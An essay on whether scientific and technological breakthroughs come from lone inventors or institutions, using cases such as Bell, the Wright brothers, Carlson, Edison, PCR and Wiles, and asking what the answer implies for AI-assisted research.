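# Lone inventors or institutions: where breakthroughs come from and what that predicts for AI

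## What the question asks

Scholars have argued for more than a century about where breakthroughs in science and technology come from. Some credit gifted individuals, and others credit the organisations that fund and staff research. Many sociologists hold that a discovery comes once knowledge and tools have advanced far enough, more or less regardless of who is working on it. The disagreement has always mattered for patents, prizes and research funding. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because people who explain past breakthroughs differently expect different things from a technology that does part of the research.

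The telephone is a convenient example. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston, applied for a patent on it. A few hours later an attorney for Elisha Gray, a professional electrical inventor, filed a caveat (a formal notice of an invention still in development) for Gray's own telephone. According to a Library of Congress timeline of Bell's life, Thomas Sanders, a leather merchant, and Gardiner Hubbard, an attorney, had been financing Bell's work under a formal partnership since February 1875, and Thomas Watson, a young electrician, was his assistant. The Patent Office issued the patent on 7 March, three days before anyone heard intelligible speech over the instrument.

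### Three questions inside one

"Who made the breakthrough?" can mean "who had the idea?", which has several answers for the telephone. Bell conceived of it in the summer of 1874. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) found that Gray was thinking about sending the voice by wire that spring, and a German schoolmaster, Johann Reis, had built a device in 1861 to reproduce music and the voice. The answer depends on whether "the idea" means the aim of transmitting speech, the method of varying an electrical resistance in time with the voice, or a working instrument.

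The question can also mean who supplied the money, tools, skilled hands and free time. Bell had almost no mechanical skill, and by Hounshell's account his apparatus improved once Hubbard paid for an electrical expert and that expert's instrument maker. Hubbard's money went into the telephone even though he wanted a multiplex telegraph, which would carry many messages over one wire, and took little interest in transmitting the voice.

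Another part of the question is whether someone else would soon have made the same invention. Somebody would probably have built a telephone without Bell, since Gray's caveat described much the same device. It is much less clear that anybody would have been selling one by 1877, because Gray thought the talking telegraph had no commercial value and dropped it when both his attorney and his backer advised him to.

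Historians and sociologists call a discovery a *multiple* if two or more people or teams make it independently at about the same time, and a *singleton* if only one does. The American sociologist Robert Merton popularized both terms, and in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) he complained that scholars kept noticing multiples but did nothing with the observation. A discovery's *counterfactual impact* is how much later, if ever, others would have made it had its discoverer not done so. The essay *Leading The Parade* gives a standard contrast between calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both worked out, and information theory, the mathematics of communication, where Claude Shannon was probably well ahead of others.

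The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* in June 2025, reasons that a very low rate of multiples would suggest that invention depends on a few exceptional people and that history could easily have gone another way. A high rate would suggest that broad forces would produce roughly the same inventions if history ran again.

It is still risky to infer a discovery's counterfactual impact from its label as a singleton. Singletons are hard to confirm, because a rival who was a year away may never publish once someone else has. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* made roughly this point, citing Gregor Mendel. His laws of heredity were neglected until several other scientists rediscovered them decades later, so although he was far ahead of everyone, his work seems to have sped up progress very little.

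The winner of a near-tie can still matter. Another commenter on the same post imagined a world in which one important discovery is made each year, each depends on the one before, and each is worth a billion dollars a year. Someone who makes next year's discovery now also brings every later one forward by a year, so the world gains a billion dollars every year for as long as the pattern lasts. This result depends entirely on the assumption that each discovery has to wait for the one before. If the later ones would have come on their original dates anyway, making one discovery a year early is worth a billion dollars, once.

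### Breakthroughs, institutions and three ways of being alone

A *breakthrough* is one of the very few discoveries or inventions that turn out to be the most influential. Researchers usually measure influence by citations, meaning how often later papers or patents refer to the work, or by historians' lists of important inventions. Citations take years to accumulate, so researchers cannot yet use them to rank work from 2026. Lists favor famous inventors, whose fame may not come only from inventing. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) attributes Bell's reputation as much to victories in court and in the marketplace as to laboratory work.

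An *institution* is a lasting organisation, such as a firm, university, state agency or AI laboratory, that supplies money, staff, equipment or checking. Sanders and Hubbard were backers, and became part of an institution only in July 1877, when the partners and Watson formed the Bell Telephone Company.

"Lone" causes the most trouble of all these words, because people use it in three senses and slide between them:

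- Without co-inventors. Bell's patent carried Bell's name only.
- Outside an organisation. Gray resigned as superintendent of the Western Electric Manufacturing Company to work on sound-frequency currents independently and full time. Bell was a professor at Boston University, but of vocal physiology and elocution, and invented on the side.
- Without support. Neither man qualifies. Gray had the money of Samuel White, who made dental equipment, and Bell had Sanders, Hubbard and Watson.

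So one writer can call Bell a lone inventor and another can deny it, and both can have their facts right. The term *lone inventor* is best kept for a person who makes a discovery without co-inventors, with any employer or backer stated separately. This matches the large statistical studies, which count the names on patents and papers and don't use payroll records. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, a study of economics working papers, notes that a solo author may draw on several research assistants while a large team of authors credits none.

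Nobody is alone in the sense of owing nothing to other people's knowledge. Merton called the "Robinson Crusoe of science" a figment, since even the most solitary researcher builds on earlier work and takes up problems that others have made prominent. This is surely true of everyone, so it doesn't help distinguish one inventor from another.

### What AI is in late 2026, and who can use it

The AI systems that matter most here are language models, which are programs containing a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A company trains a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text and adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. The company then trains it further on conversations and on tasks, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can score the answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in November 2022.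 Their successors write, program, calculate and search for proofs well enough to be useful to professional researchers. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie, the only listed author, thanks Google's Gemini 4 Argon for writing the draft, Anthropic's Claude Fable for editing it and managing the revision, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for helping with code and with checking documents.

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, alone or with other agents. The model writes a command, software runs it, and the model uses the resulting text to choose its next command. This loop can continue for hours or days. An agent can also start other agents and divide the work among them, so a short instruction can set off a large amount of work. In August 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a software developer with no advanced mathematical training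 gave a Claude model a few plain words of instruction, and the model put about 60 sub-agents to work on a famous problem about prime numbers.

That developer worked at Anthropic, and outsiders could not use the model. There are three main kinds of access. Anyone can use a *public model*, usually for a fee, but it runs on the company's computers, and the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse or close an account. An *unreleased model* is used inside a laboratory but is not available to the public. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 4 or V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its maker cannot take it back, and users can train away its restrictions, though running a large one still takes expensive hardware.

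AI models improve fairly predictably with more parameters, more training data and more computing power for training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Companies can therefore build better models by spending more, but the cost of the strongest models keeps rising and few organisations can afford it. As a result, a handful of firms own the leading models and most of the computing power for training and running them.

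### Why AI reopens the question

By the early 2020s, the evidence seemed increasingly to favour institutions. The average number of authors on a scientific paper had been rising for decades, and solo papers were disappearing from many fields. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 million works, found that the decline in solo authorship halted, and partly reversed, at about the time of ChatGPT's release. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the change, and a solo paper is rarely a breakthrough. Still, most observers of science had expected the decline to continue.

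AI might let one inventor do work that once needed a staff. While Thomas Edison was developing electric light at Menlo Park, his staff grew to between 50 and 60 men, including experimenters, machinists, chemists, a draftsman, a lamp-blower and a bookkeeper, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Expanding the Laboratory*. One person with a few AI agents could now get the calculations, drawings, accounts and reading of the technical literature done in an afternoon. These are mostly *codifiable tasks*, ones that software can do once it is capable enough. Someone would still have to blow the glass for the lamps. How far AI frees an inventor from needing a staff therefore depends on how much of the staff's work is codifiable, which differs enormously between mathematics and, say, chemistry.

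It is also unsettled whether AI helps individuals more than groups. One participant in the pilot study behind *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) called it "a multiplier for personal work, not team work", but that is an impression from a small exercise. In Fourie's data, by contrast, economics papers that disclose AI use credit more human research assistants than other papers by the same economist. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie treats both tendencies as real, noting that AI use is associated with larger research teams overall and that individuals using AI now produce research-grade mathematics.

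Ownership complicates this further. Edison's rivals could not rent Menlo Park, but a mathematician today can rent access to a model close to the best in the world. The company that provides it is also a competitor, with a newer, unreleased model and far more computing power. A person working alone with AI may have no co-inventor or employer but still depend on a very large institution for every step.

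### Three positions and their predictions

Supporters of each main position on breakthroughs start from a different one of the three questions, which is partly why they so often talk past one another.

People who credit individuals for breakthroughs think the idea matters most. They argue that many people may have the same facts and money, but very few see what to do with them. Telegraph experts, for example, dismissed the telephone as a toy. Even Merton, who was skeptical of heroic accounts of discovery, granted that a scientific genius does the work of "a considerable array of other scientists", in a passage reproduced in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. If this view is right, AI readily supplies most of what gifted people used to lack, and judgement becomes the scarce resource. Breakthroughs should then come from scattered individuals with public models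 and a good sense of which problems to work on. Epstein's *The unpopular truth about the myth of the lone genius* reports a similar remark by Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, that defining a good problem is the most important skill and is becoming more important with AI.

People who credit institutions for breakthroughs think most good ideas fail for lack of money, equipment, colleagues and patient checking, and that research needs more of all these as it gets harder. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Schneier on Security, 2026) draws on this view to argue against AI companies paying fortunes for individual stars, because science is a team effort. For AI, the view implies that large laboratories will lead and perhaps pull further ahead, since they have the unreleased models, the computing power to run thousands of agents, and the staff and instruments to test what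 the agents propose.

According to the ripe-time position, if one person had not made a discovery, someone else soon would have. Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn their attention to a problem. Lemley, a professor of patent law, similarly argues that near-simultaneous discovery is normal in the history of invention, even for the most celebrated machines. If the same holds for AI, capable models will bring many discoveries forward at once, several groups will often reach the same result within weeks of each other, and disputes over priority will multiply. One laboratory's decision to hold back a discovery, or to avoid a dangerous line of research, would then cause only a short delay.

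## The case for individuals

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave a leading part in economic life to individual entrepreneurs, who need not have thought of anything new. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (first published in German in 1911), he argued that economies develop through "new combinations": new goods, methods of production, markets, sources of supply and ways of organising an industry. An entrepreneur is someone who carries out one of these combinations. Schumpeter thought that the ideas for them were always abundant, and often known to many people, but that hardly anyone acted on them.

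Schumpeter gave three reasons for this. Someone who leaves the usual routine lacks reliable information and has to act on intuition. Habit makes people reluctant to try a new thing even when it is no harder than the old one. And other people resist, from threatened competitors to customers who won't buy. He thought overcoming these obstacles took will more than intellect. Bell and Gray fit this well, since both had the idea of the telephone but only Bell pursued it. Schumpeter also held that new firms usually carry out the innovation, starting up beside the old ones. Stage-coach owners, for example, generally did not build the railways.

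Schumpeter put two limits on the theory. He expected entrepreneurs to matter less as firms learned to calculate more things reliably in advance and so needed less intuition. He also saw large combines starting to innovate internally, and later used this to argue for big firms.

### Sixty-one inventions

By the 1950s, large firms seemed to have replaced individuals as the main source of invention. John Kenneth Galbraith called it a "pleasant fiction" that small men still produced technical change (quoted in Westrum, *The Independent Inventor*, 2009). The Oxford economist John Jewkes, with David Sawers and Richard Stillerman, tested this claim in *The Sources of Invention* (1958, enlarged in 1969) by tracing the origins of sixty-one inventions, from acrylic fibres to the zip fastener. They chose the inventions as a fair cross-section of the previous fifty years of technical progress, but left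 out atomic energy and space satellites.

Jewkes summarised the results in *The Sources of Invention* (1958), an article reprinted by FEE, an American free-market foundation. He classed more than half of the cases as individual inventions. Two musicians laid the groundwork for Kodachrome colour film, and a young man who was neither a scientist nor a sailor invented the gyrocompass. People outside the aircraft-engine industry pioneered the jet engine in both Britain and Germany, and the engine makers joined in late. Large firms also had successes, including nylon and the transistor, and some cases were too mixed for him to classify.

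"Individual" is defined broadly here, covering both people who worked on their own behalf, often with little money, and employees of places such as universities that let them choose their own work. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a free-market tract that follows Jewkes's book closely, lists penicillin, insulin and the cyclotron among the individual inventions, though all three owed a good deal to university laboratories. If Jewkes's majority was narrow, counting the university cases as institutional would reverse it. The count is better evidence that people who choose their own problems are productive than that they can do without institutions.

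Jewkes's list also includes only inventions that worked, so it can show what share of important inventions came from individuals, but not what share of individuals' attempts succeeded. If nine out of ten people trying to invent things in 1920 were independents, producing half of the successes would be a poor showing. Patent counts in Hintz, *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D*, provide a rough check. Individuals received more American patents than companies did until the early 1930s, and nearly half of the total through the 1950s. Individuals' share of Jewkes's list is therefore about what one would expect from their share of patents.

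Jewkes and his colleagues left development, the work of turning an invention into something people can buy, out of their count, and they accepted that it had become more expensive, especially in chemicals. But they argued that development tasks vary so much that no single type of organisation does all of them best, so it helps to have firms of many sizes trying. Even so, a large firm often finished what an individual had started. A big photographic company took up Kodachrome, and oil companies developed the first successful catalytic process for cracking petroleum after a wealthy engineer sold it to them.

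Jewkes thought individuals did well partly because no team can combine ideas as effectively as a single mind. Members of a team spend time explaining their ideas to each other, and they all have to take the same approach. He accepted that specialisation made teamwork unavoidable, but called teamwork second best. He also noted that the working groups inside big laboratories were normally small, with a few people supplying most of the originality. Nylon, for example, came from a small group under one outstanding chemist.

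### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

The aeroplane is the favourite example of individuals beating an institution. Samuel Langley was secretary of the Smithsonian Institution and, unofficially, the leading scientist in the United States. In 1896 he flew two unmanned steam-powered models up to 4,200 feet. Two years later the War Department agreed to give him $50,000 for a machine that could carry a man. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who had a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, paid for their own experiments.

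Orville later recalled that inventing the aeroplane had cost about $1,000, according to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville*, though this leaves out the brothers' time. By late 1900 Langley employed seven machinists and three carpenters, and *Financial History* (2017) puts his payroll at $800 a month, not counting the salary of his chief engineer, Charles Manly, or the cost of the engine and the houseboat he launched from. When the army's money ran out, he drew on gifts to the Smithsonian, including one from Alexander Graham Bell.

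The money bought an excellent engine. Manly's engine produced 52 horsepower and weighed 124 pounds, whereas the Wrights flew on 12 horsepower, according to *A Quick Comparison*. The airframe was the problem. Langley enlarged his 1896 model without considering other designs, as *Manned Flight Attempts* recounts, so a structure that suited a 24-pound model had to hold together at more than 600 pounds. Enlarging an aircraft is risky because doubling every dimension gives four times the wing area but about eight times the weight.

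Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* describes other weaknesses. The controls were so crude that Manly, who was also the pilot, would have been little more than a passenger. The catapult strained the untried structure most at the moment of launch. On 7 October 1903 the machine fell straight into the Potomac, and on 8 December its rear wings began to fold before it reached the end of the launch rail.

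The Wrights, meanwhile, had built a kite in 1899 and then one piloted glider a year for three years. They built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901. Each machine used what they had learned from the one before, and only the fifth had an engine. On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second failure, it made four flights, the longest of 852 feet. With two more machines, they had a practical aeroplane by the end of 1905. They had the advantage of finding their mistakes cheaply and one at a time, while Langley tested his full-size structure, controls and launching gear all at once with Manly on board.

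The contrast between Langley and the Wrights is weaker evidence against institutions than it looks. No committee imposed the design on Langley, who had asked the army board to leave the conditions of the work to him as far as possible. The Wrights worked as a pair, and Westrum points out that they had help with their engine. They had written to the Smithsonian to ask what to read, and they said that Langley's interest in flight first gave them confidence that the problem could be solved. Many other people tried to fly at their own expense and failed.

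Langley's funding may still have hurt him, because it would have been awkward to tell the board that he wanted to go back to gliders. According to Financial History, the army would pay the second $25,000 only once he could demonstrate substantial progress.

### Carlson and the companies that refused him

Unlike the Wrights, Chester Carlson needed other people's approval, so his case is a more direct test of how institutions judge an outsider's idea. Carlson worked in the patent department of an electrical firm and made his first dry photocopy in a rented room in Queens, New York, in October 1938. Over the next several years, more than twenty companies turned the process down, including IBM, Kodak and General Electric. They had plausible reasons to refuse. Carlson's demonstration was crude, offices already had carbon paper, and nobody had shown that people would pay for more copies.

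In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio, agreed to develop Chester Carlson's photocopying process. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper, then took a licence and eventually renamed itself Xerox. Historians reasonably count Carlson among the independents who kept inventing alongside corporate laboratories, as in *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D*, but he needed other people at every stage. Other institutions had refused the invention, and he found Battelle only because there were many to ask.

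### Many independent deciders

The general argument is that people in a large organisation have to justify their choice of projects to one another, but some valuable ideas look unpromising until somebody tries them. A system of a few large organisations will therefore miss some of the best ideas, and one in which many people decide independently will catch more of them.

Decent evidence suggests that large organisations play safe. Jewkes thought that committees brush aside hunches in favour of ideas that people can set out systematically. Westrum quotes a manager at the farm-machinery maker John Deere, who said that his operation mostly improved proven concepts and that many new ones came from individual inventors and small shops. But managers can resist this tendency. In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) reviewed how industrial laboratories worked and found that managers controlled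 research more loosely the more ambitious it was. Nylon came from a project that Du Pont had allowed to begin with no practical goal.

It is harder to dispute that good ideas can look bad beforehand. Nelson describes an unusually clear example from radio. After the First World War, physicists believed that only long radio waves could travel far, so the law reserved those for commercial stations and left the short waves to amateurs. Once their equipment improved, the amateurs were soon reaching further than the commercial stations. Scientists looked for an explanation and found that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects short waves. Nobody had selected these amateurs for talent, but they had the use of wavelengths that the experts considered nearly worthless.

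Companies are not much better at judging their own projects. Nelson cites a survey of 120 large firms in which the median firm reported that 60% of its research projects never led to a commercial product or process. Hindsight exaggerates the problem, though, because some ideas look important only in retrospect. The companies that refused Carlson presumably refused many bad ideas for the same reasons.

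The benefit of having many deciders is partly arithmetic. Suppose each decider has a 90% chance of rejecting a good but odd idea. If twenty people judge it independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With fifty people, it is about 0.5%. Having more deciders also means that more bad ideas get a trial, which Jewkes accepted.

This only works if the judgements are separate. Twenty firms that hire from the same universities and read the same journals judge more like one firm than twenty, which may be why Carlson was refused so many times. Outsiders are valuable because they don't share the insiders' assumptions. The Mises Institute tract mentions an undertaker who invented automatic telephone dialling and a vet who invented the pneumatic tyre.

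The arithmetic also holds if the deciders are twenty firms instead of individuals, or twenty groups within one firm that are free to ignore head office. Nelson reports that RAND Corporation researchers found that the more successful military projects they studied explored and tested several alternatives early. Individuals don't need permission, but they run out of money sooner.

Survivorship bias is a serious problem for arguments from famous cases, because a person who spends twenty years on a useless machine in a garage usually leaves no record. Westrum surveyed independent patent-holders, mostly in Michigan, to measure ordinary results, and found that about a third of their patents had made a profit. But only 11% of the nearly 7,800 people who got a single postcard replied, and only 37% of the 877 he contacted repeatedly did. If a third of the respondents in each group had made money and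 nobody else had, the true rates would be about 4% and 12%. The survey also missed most hopeless schemes, because they never reach a patent.

This is discouraging for someone deciding whether to quit a job and invent things. It is a weaker objection to having many people decide what to try, which could be worthwhile even if nearly all of them fail.

### The argument applied to AI

Independent inventors became scarcer in the early twentieth century, partly because inventing required more capital. In *The Decline of the Independent Inventor*, Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2005) followed the careers of productive American inventors and found them increasingly likely to form long-term ties with firms. They attributed this to the growing need for money and skills, and to the difficulty of getting support without an established reputation. If they are right, a technology that supplies skills at low cost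 should bring back some independent inventors.

In *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an essay from spring 2026, an economic historian at Johns Hopkins University argues that reaching a world market used to take a billion-dollar factory but now takes only a laptop for digital products. The essay also argues that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and that the hardware to run them keeps getting cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, what costs $10,000 today will cost about $300 in a decade.

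The essay is mostly about software for small groups of customers, and few such products will be breakthroughs. The same mechanism might apply to research, since someone who can build and test an idea alone doesn't have to persuade a committee first. In 2026 an amateur used AI to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But cheap hardware helps people run models, not train leading ones, so independents depend on at least one large organisation continuing to give its models away.

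Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that countries make frontier breakthroughs through decentralised exploration, while central coordination suits catching up and refinement. Soviet planners ran their electronics industry centrally and fell behind Silicon Valley. Japanese firms put about two-thirds of their research into improving processes, which worked well in cars but badly once software became the frontier. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to newcomers. Frey worries that AI is instead becoming concentrated, with Microsoft and OpenAI together holding about 70% of the commercial market for language models and Nvidia supplying about 92% of the specialised chips.

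Frey's evidence from AI is now out of date. He argued that scale was not enough, because language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5% on a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC, where leaner methods had passed 20%. Large models have since scored far above both. His historical argument doesn't depend on this evidence, but it supports many competing firms rather than lone inventors. DeepSeek, one of his examples of an innovative outsider, is a company with staff and a great deal of computing power.

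Frey also imagines a language model trained on the writings of 1633, which would have reproduced the view that the sun goes round the earth. Models can now get past received opinion in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. In other fields the worry is more serious, because the arithmetic depends on people choosing independently. If millions of people ask the same few models which ideas are worth pursuing, their choices may end up nearly as alike as those of a few large firms. But a model will usually work on an eccentric idea if its user insists, whereas more than twenty companies turned Carlson down.

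Schumpeter's early theory suggests a different difficulty. He expected intuition to lose value as more became calculable, and AI makes many things calculable. A laboratory that can afford to try ten thousand approaches to a problem has less need for someone who can guess the right one. Individuals would then do best on problems that no laboratory has thought to work on and whose solutions are cheap to test.

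## The case for institutions

Galbraith's jibe about the "pleasant fiction" of the small inventor, which Jewkes tested, came from an argument about cost. In *American Capitalism* (1952), Galbraith wrote that inventors had already made most of the "cheap and simple inventions", a passage that Westrum quotes and disputes. He argued that the rest would take trained scientists, equipment and years of spending before any return. A small firm in a crowded market could not afford this, because competitors would copy the result and drive the price down. A few large firms could, since they had steady profits and could expect to keep some of the gain.

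Galbraith, in *The New Industrial State* (1967, later revised), went further and credited modern technology to a method of organisation that takes ordinary people, teaches each of them one narrow subject thoroughly, and combines what they know. He argued that this "dispenses with the need for genius" and that the results are less inspiring but far more predictable. His example, the flights to the moon, suits the argument unusually well because the engineers knew the physics and everybody agreed on what would count as success. Chester Carlson's photocopier had no such agreed target, which is partly why so many companies refused it.

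Westrum complains that Galbraith gave no evidence for his claim about cheap inventions, and taken literally the claim is wrong. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started Apple in a garage a quarter of a century later, partly with money from selling a van. The economist Diane Coyle has called Galbraith's view "complete nonsense", arguing that big firms mostly make incremental improvements and small newcomers bring the radical ones. Soft Machines' *Does radical innovation best get done by big firms or little ones?*, a blog post replying to Coyle, argues that Galbraith was right about his own time. Coyle's and Galbraith's views are easier to reconcile if the stock of cheap inventions is not fixed. Expensive research keeps making new things cheap enough for individuals to try. Two people could build a computer in the 1970s, for example, because semiconductor companies had put a processor on a single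 chip and were selling it for about $25.

### Large firms and routine innovation

Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), called large-scale enterprise the "most powerful engine" of economic progress. He argued that the usual theory, in which a monopolist charges more and produces less than competing firms would, applies only if they all use the same methods, and that large firms often have better ones. He also thought that perfect competition would stop new industries from starting. If rivals can enter a field as soon as somebody opens it, nobody recovers the cost of opening it, so an innovator needs some temporary protection from competition.

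Schumpeter cited the Aluminum Company of America, then the only American producer of the metal. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of aluminum fell by about 91% after inflation and output grew from 30 tonnes to 103,400, even though the patents expired in 1909. These figures show that a dominant firm can improve very quickly, but not that it improved faster than a dozen competitors would have. Schumpeter replied that his critics were merely assuming the competitors would have done as well.

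His other argument was that innovation was becoming routine. He wrote that teams of trained specialists now "turn out what is required and make it work in predictable ways", so flashes of genius mattered less. Consumers had also grown so used to new products that an entrepreneur no longer needed much willpower to overcome their resistance. He compared this change to what had happened to generals. Napoleon's soldiers had to feel his presence on the battlefield, but the modern commander had become an office worker who was not always hard to replace.

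Historians of technology have often described this as a late change of mind, brought on by seeing American corporations up close. Langlois (2026) shows that Schumpeter had written much the same in the revised edition of *The Theory of Economic Development*. Essential Scholars (2022) reproduces an earlier passage, from a 1928 essay, in which Schumpeter wrote that innovation inside big firms goes on "largely independently of individual persons".

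Langlois accepts that Schumpeter was consistent but thinks he was wrong. Schumpeter assumed that scientific knowledge would gradually replace the rough, local knowledge people gain from experience. Langlois argues that firms still need local knowledge to guess what customers may want, or to see which existing technologies could be combined in a new way. He is surely right about markets, since nobody in 1940 could have calculated how many photocopies offices would make. His objection is weaker for research in which a test can settle the question, because a laboratory can run more tests.

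### The burden of knowledge

Neither Galbraith nor Schumpeter explained why research should keep getting harder for one person. The economist Benjamin Jones offered a mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008; final version 2009). Nobody is born knowing what a field has already found out, so as knowledge accumulates, each new inventor has more to learn. Jones calls this the *burden of knowledge*. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower part of the field, which means they need colleagues.

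At its core, Jones's model compares the amount of knowledge that a field such as aircraft design rests on, D, with the amount one person learns, K. One person covers a fraction K/D of the field, so the smallest team that covers all of it has D/K members, rounded up. If D/K is 1.5, the team needs two people. Now suppose the field's knowledge doubles over a generation, while its students learn 20% more than their teachers did. D/K rises to 2.5, and the team needs three people. Each of them has learned more than anyone on the old team but knows a smaller share of the field.

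Jones looked for these effects in American patents granted between 1963 and 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he found birth dates for about 56,000 people by matching names and postcodes against a public-records website. Among inventors who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by about two-thirds of a year per decade. The chance that a solo inventor would change fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade. Average team size grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. It grew in all 36 technological categories and under every type of owner, so the rise of corporate laboratories cannot be the whole explanation.

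These trends are harder to explain together than separately. Universities might be lengthening degrees for their own reasons, and firms might be putting more names on patents. But people who study longer should end up with broader knowledge unless their field is growing faster than they can learn it, and Jones found that inventors were studying longer while becoming more specialized. The age figures are the weakest evidence, because the inventors whose birth dates could be matched were not a random sample. The effect on age is also small, at under three years over four decades. If the burden of knowledge has made individuals less capable, it has done so mainly by narrowing their expertise.

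Jones also compared fields at a single point in time, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back. Patents with more prior knowledge behind them had larger teams, and solo inventors in deeper fields switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and patents on amusement devices 1.41. But the age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field, which is surprising if drugs take so much more learning than amusement devices. Jones argues that people choose careers partly by what they pay. More people enter easy fields and fewer enter hard ones until lifetime incomes even out, at which point the same amount of education is worthwhile in both. Inventors in deeper fields then deal with all of the extra depth by specialising more, not by studying longer. Jones built the model to fit the similar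 ages across fields, so they cannot also count as a test of it.

Jones's best illustration is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea at Intel, and Stan Mazor worked on the design with him, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could. However, Jones's evidence is about teams, and a team need not belong to an institution, as the Wright brothers showed. Institutions help because somebody has to find the third specialist and pay all three until there is something to sell, which is easiest for an organisation that already employs them.

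Jones saw two ways to escape the growing burden of knowledge. Opportunities might grow fast enough to make up for the longer time it takes to learn a field, or a scientific revolution might simplify the field and make much of the old learning unnecessary. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* emphasizes the second. When astronomers replaced circular orbits with ellipses, they no longer needed Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles. Much old learning also became unnecessary when chemistry replaced alchemy.

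The burden of knowledge need not always rise, because a breakthrough can reduce what later students have to learn, as Johannes Kepler's did in astronomy. But his case gives the lone thinker less support than it first seems to. Kepler himself had to know both the old system and the new one, and he tried a version of Ptolemy's methods before he arrived at the ellipse. He also relied on decades of observations by Tycho Brahe, whose observatory the Danish crown had paid for.

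### Behind four celebrated names

The support behind famous individuals is a good place to test the institutional view, because their names usually serve as evidence against it.

In the autumn of 1878, before Thomas Edison had a lamp that lasted, investors including partners of the banker J. P. Morgan set up the Edison Electric Light Company and funded his research. Their money paid for vacuum pumps, a glass-blower, the mathematician Francis Upton and the rest of the Menlo Park staff. The idea of a glowing filament was decades old, and rivals were working on it. Edison's own contribution was seeing that the filament needed a high resistance. A lamp with a hundred times the resistance gives the same light on a tenth of the current, and because losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, the copper mains need only a hundredth of the cross-section. He seems to have reached this idea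 before most of the help arrived. But he depended on the laboratory to find a material that would glow for hours, which meant testing one after another in a good vacuum.

Bell had the idea for the telephone some months before his partnership with Sanders and Hubbard began, so the idea did not depend on them. Their money let him teach less and experiment more. Bell had promised to hold back his American patent application until an associate could file in Britain, but Hubbard lost patience and had the lawyers file it. As a result, it arrived a few hours ahead of Gray's caveat. Without Hubbard, somebody else might well have had the patent.

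Kary Mullis ran a laboratory at Cetus, a California biotechnology company, that made short strands of DNA to order. In 1983, on a night drive to his cabin, he thought of the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR. PCR uses two short strands to mark the ends of a stretch of DNA, and an enzyme copies what lies between them. Each round of heating and cooling doubles the number of copies, so thirty rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion. Mullis struggled for months to get convincing results. Cetus then assigned other scientists, including Randall Saiki, Henry Erlich and Norman Arnheim, who got PCR working reliably on human genes. Colleagues later purified an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium that survives the heating, so users no longer had to add fresh enzyme every round. One of the two basic patents names only Mullis, and the other also names five colleagues. Cetus never asked for PCR,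 but the idea owed something to Mullis's job, because he had plenty of synthetic DNA when most laboratories had little.

Andrew Wiles comes closest to the popular picture of a genius working alone, but he needed other mathematicians to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. From 1986 he worked on it in private for about seven years, mostly at home. He held posts at Princeton and, from 1988 to 1990, at Oxford, and almost nobody at either knew what he was working on. The strategy was his own, but it relied on Kenneth Ribet's recent proof that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and on methods that other mathematicians published while he was at work. He announced a proof in June 1993, but Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague who was checking it for a journal, asked about a step that turned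 out to be faulty. Wiles could not repair it alone, so he brought in Richard Taylor, a former student, and they finished in September 1994.

### Whether support earns credit

Paying for Bell's work did not make Gardiner Hubbard an inventor of the telephone. One way to sort these cases is to ask whether someone else could have filled the same role. Another rich man's money would have served Bell as well as Sanders's did. The people who got PCR working or repaired Wiles's proof were much harder to replace, and some of them did more than support the work. Taylor is a co-author of one of the two papers that contain the proof, and Cetus's lawyers judged that five of Mullis's colleagues were inventors of part of the PCR method.

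Being paid by an institution doesn't mean taking direction from it. No institution chose the problem in any of the four cases, which favours individuals. Hubbard wanted a different invention, Cetus was not looking for a way to copy DNA, and Wiles's universities didn't know what he was working on. Edison's investors came closest to commissioning a breakthrough, but they were funding a plan that he had pitched to them. These cases therefore give little support to institutions that pick projects by committee.

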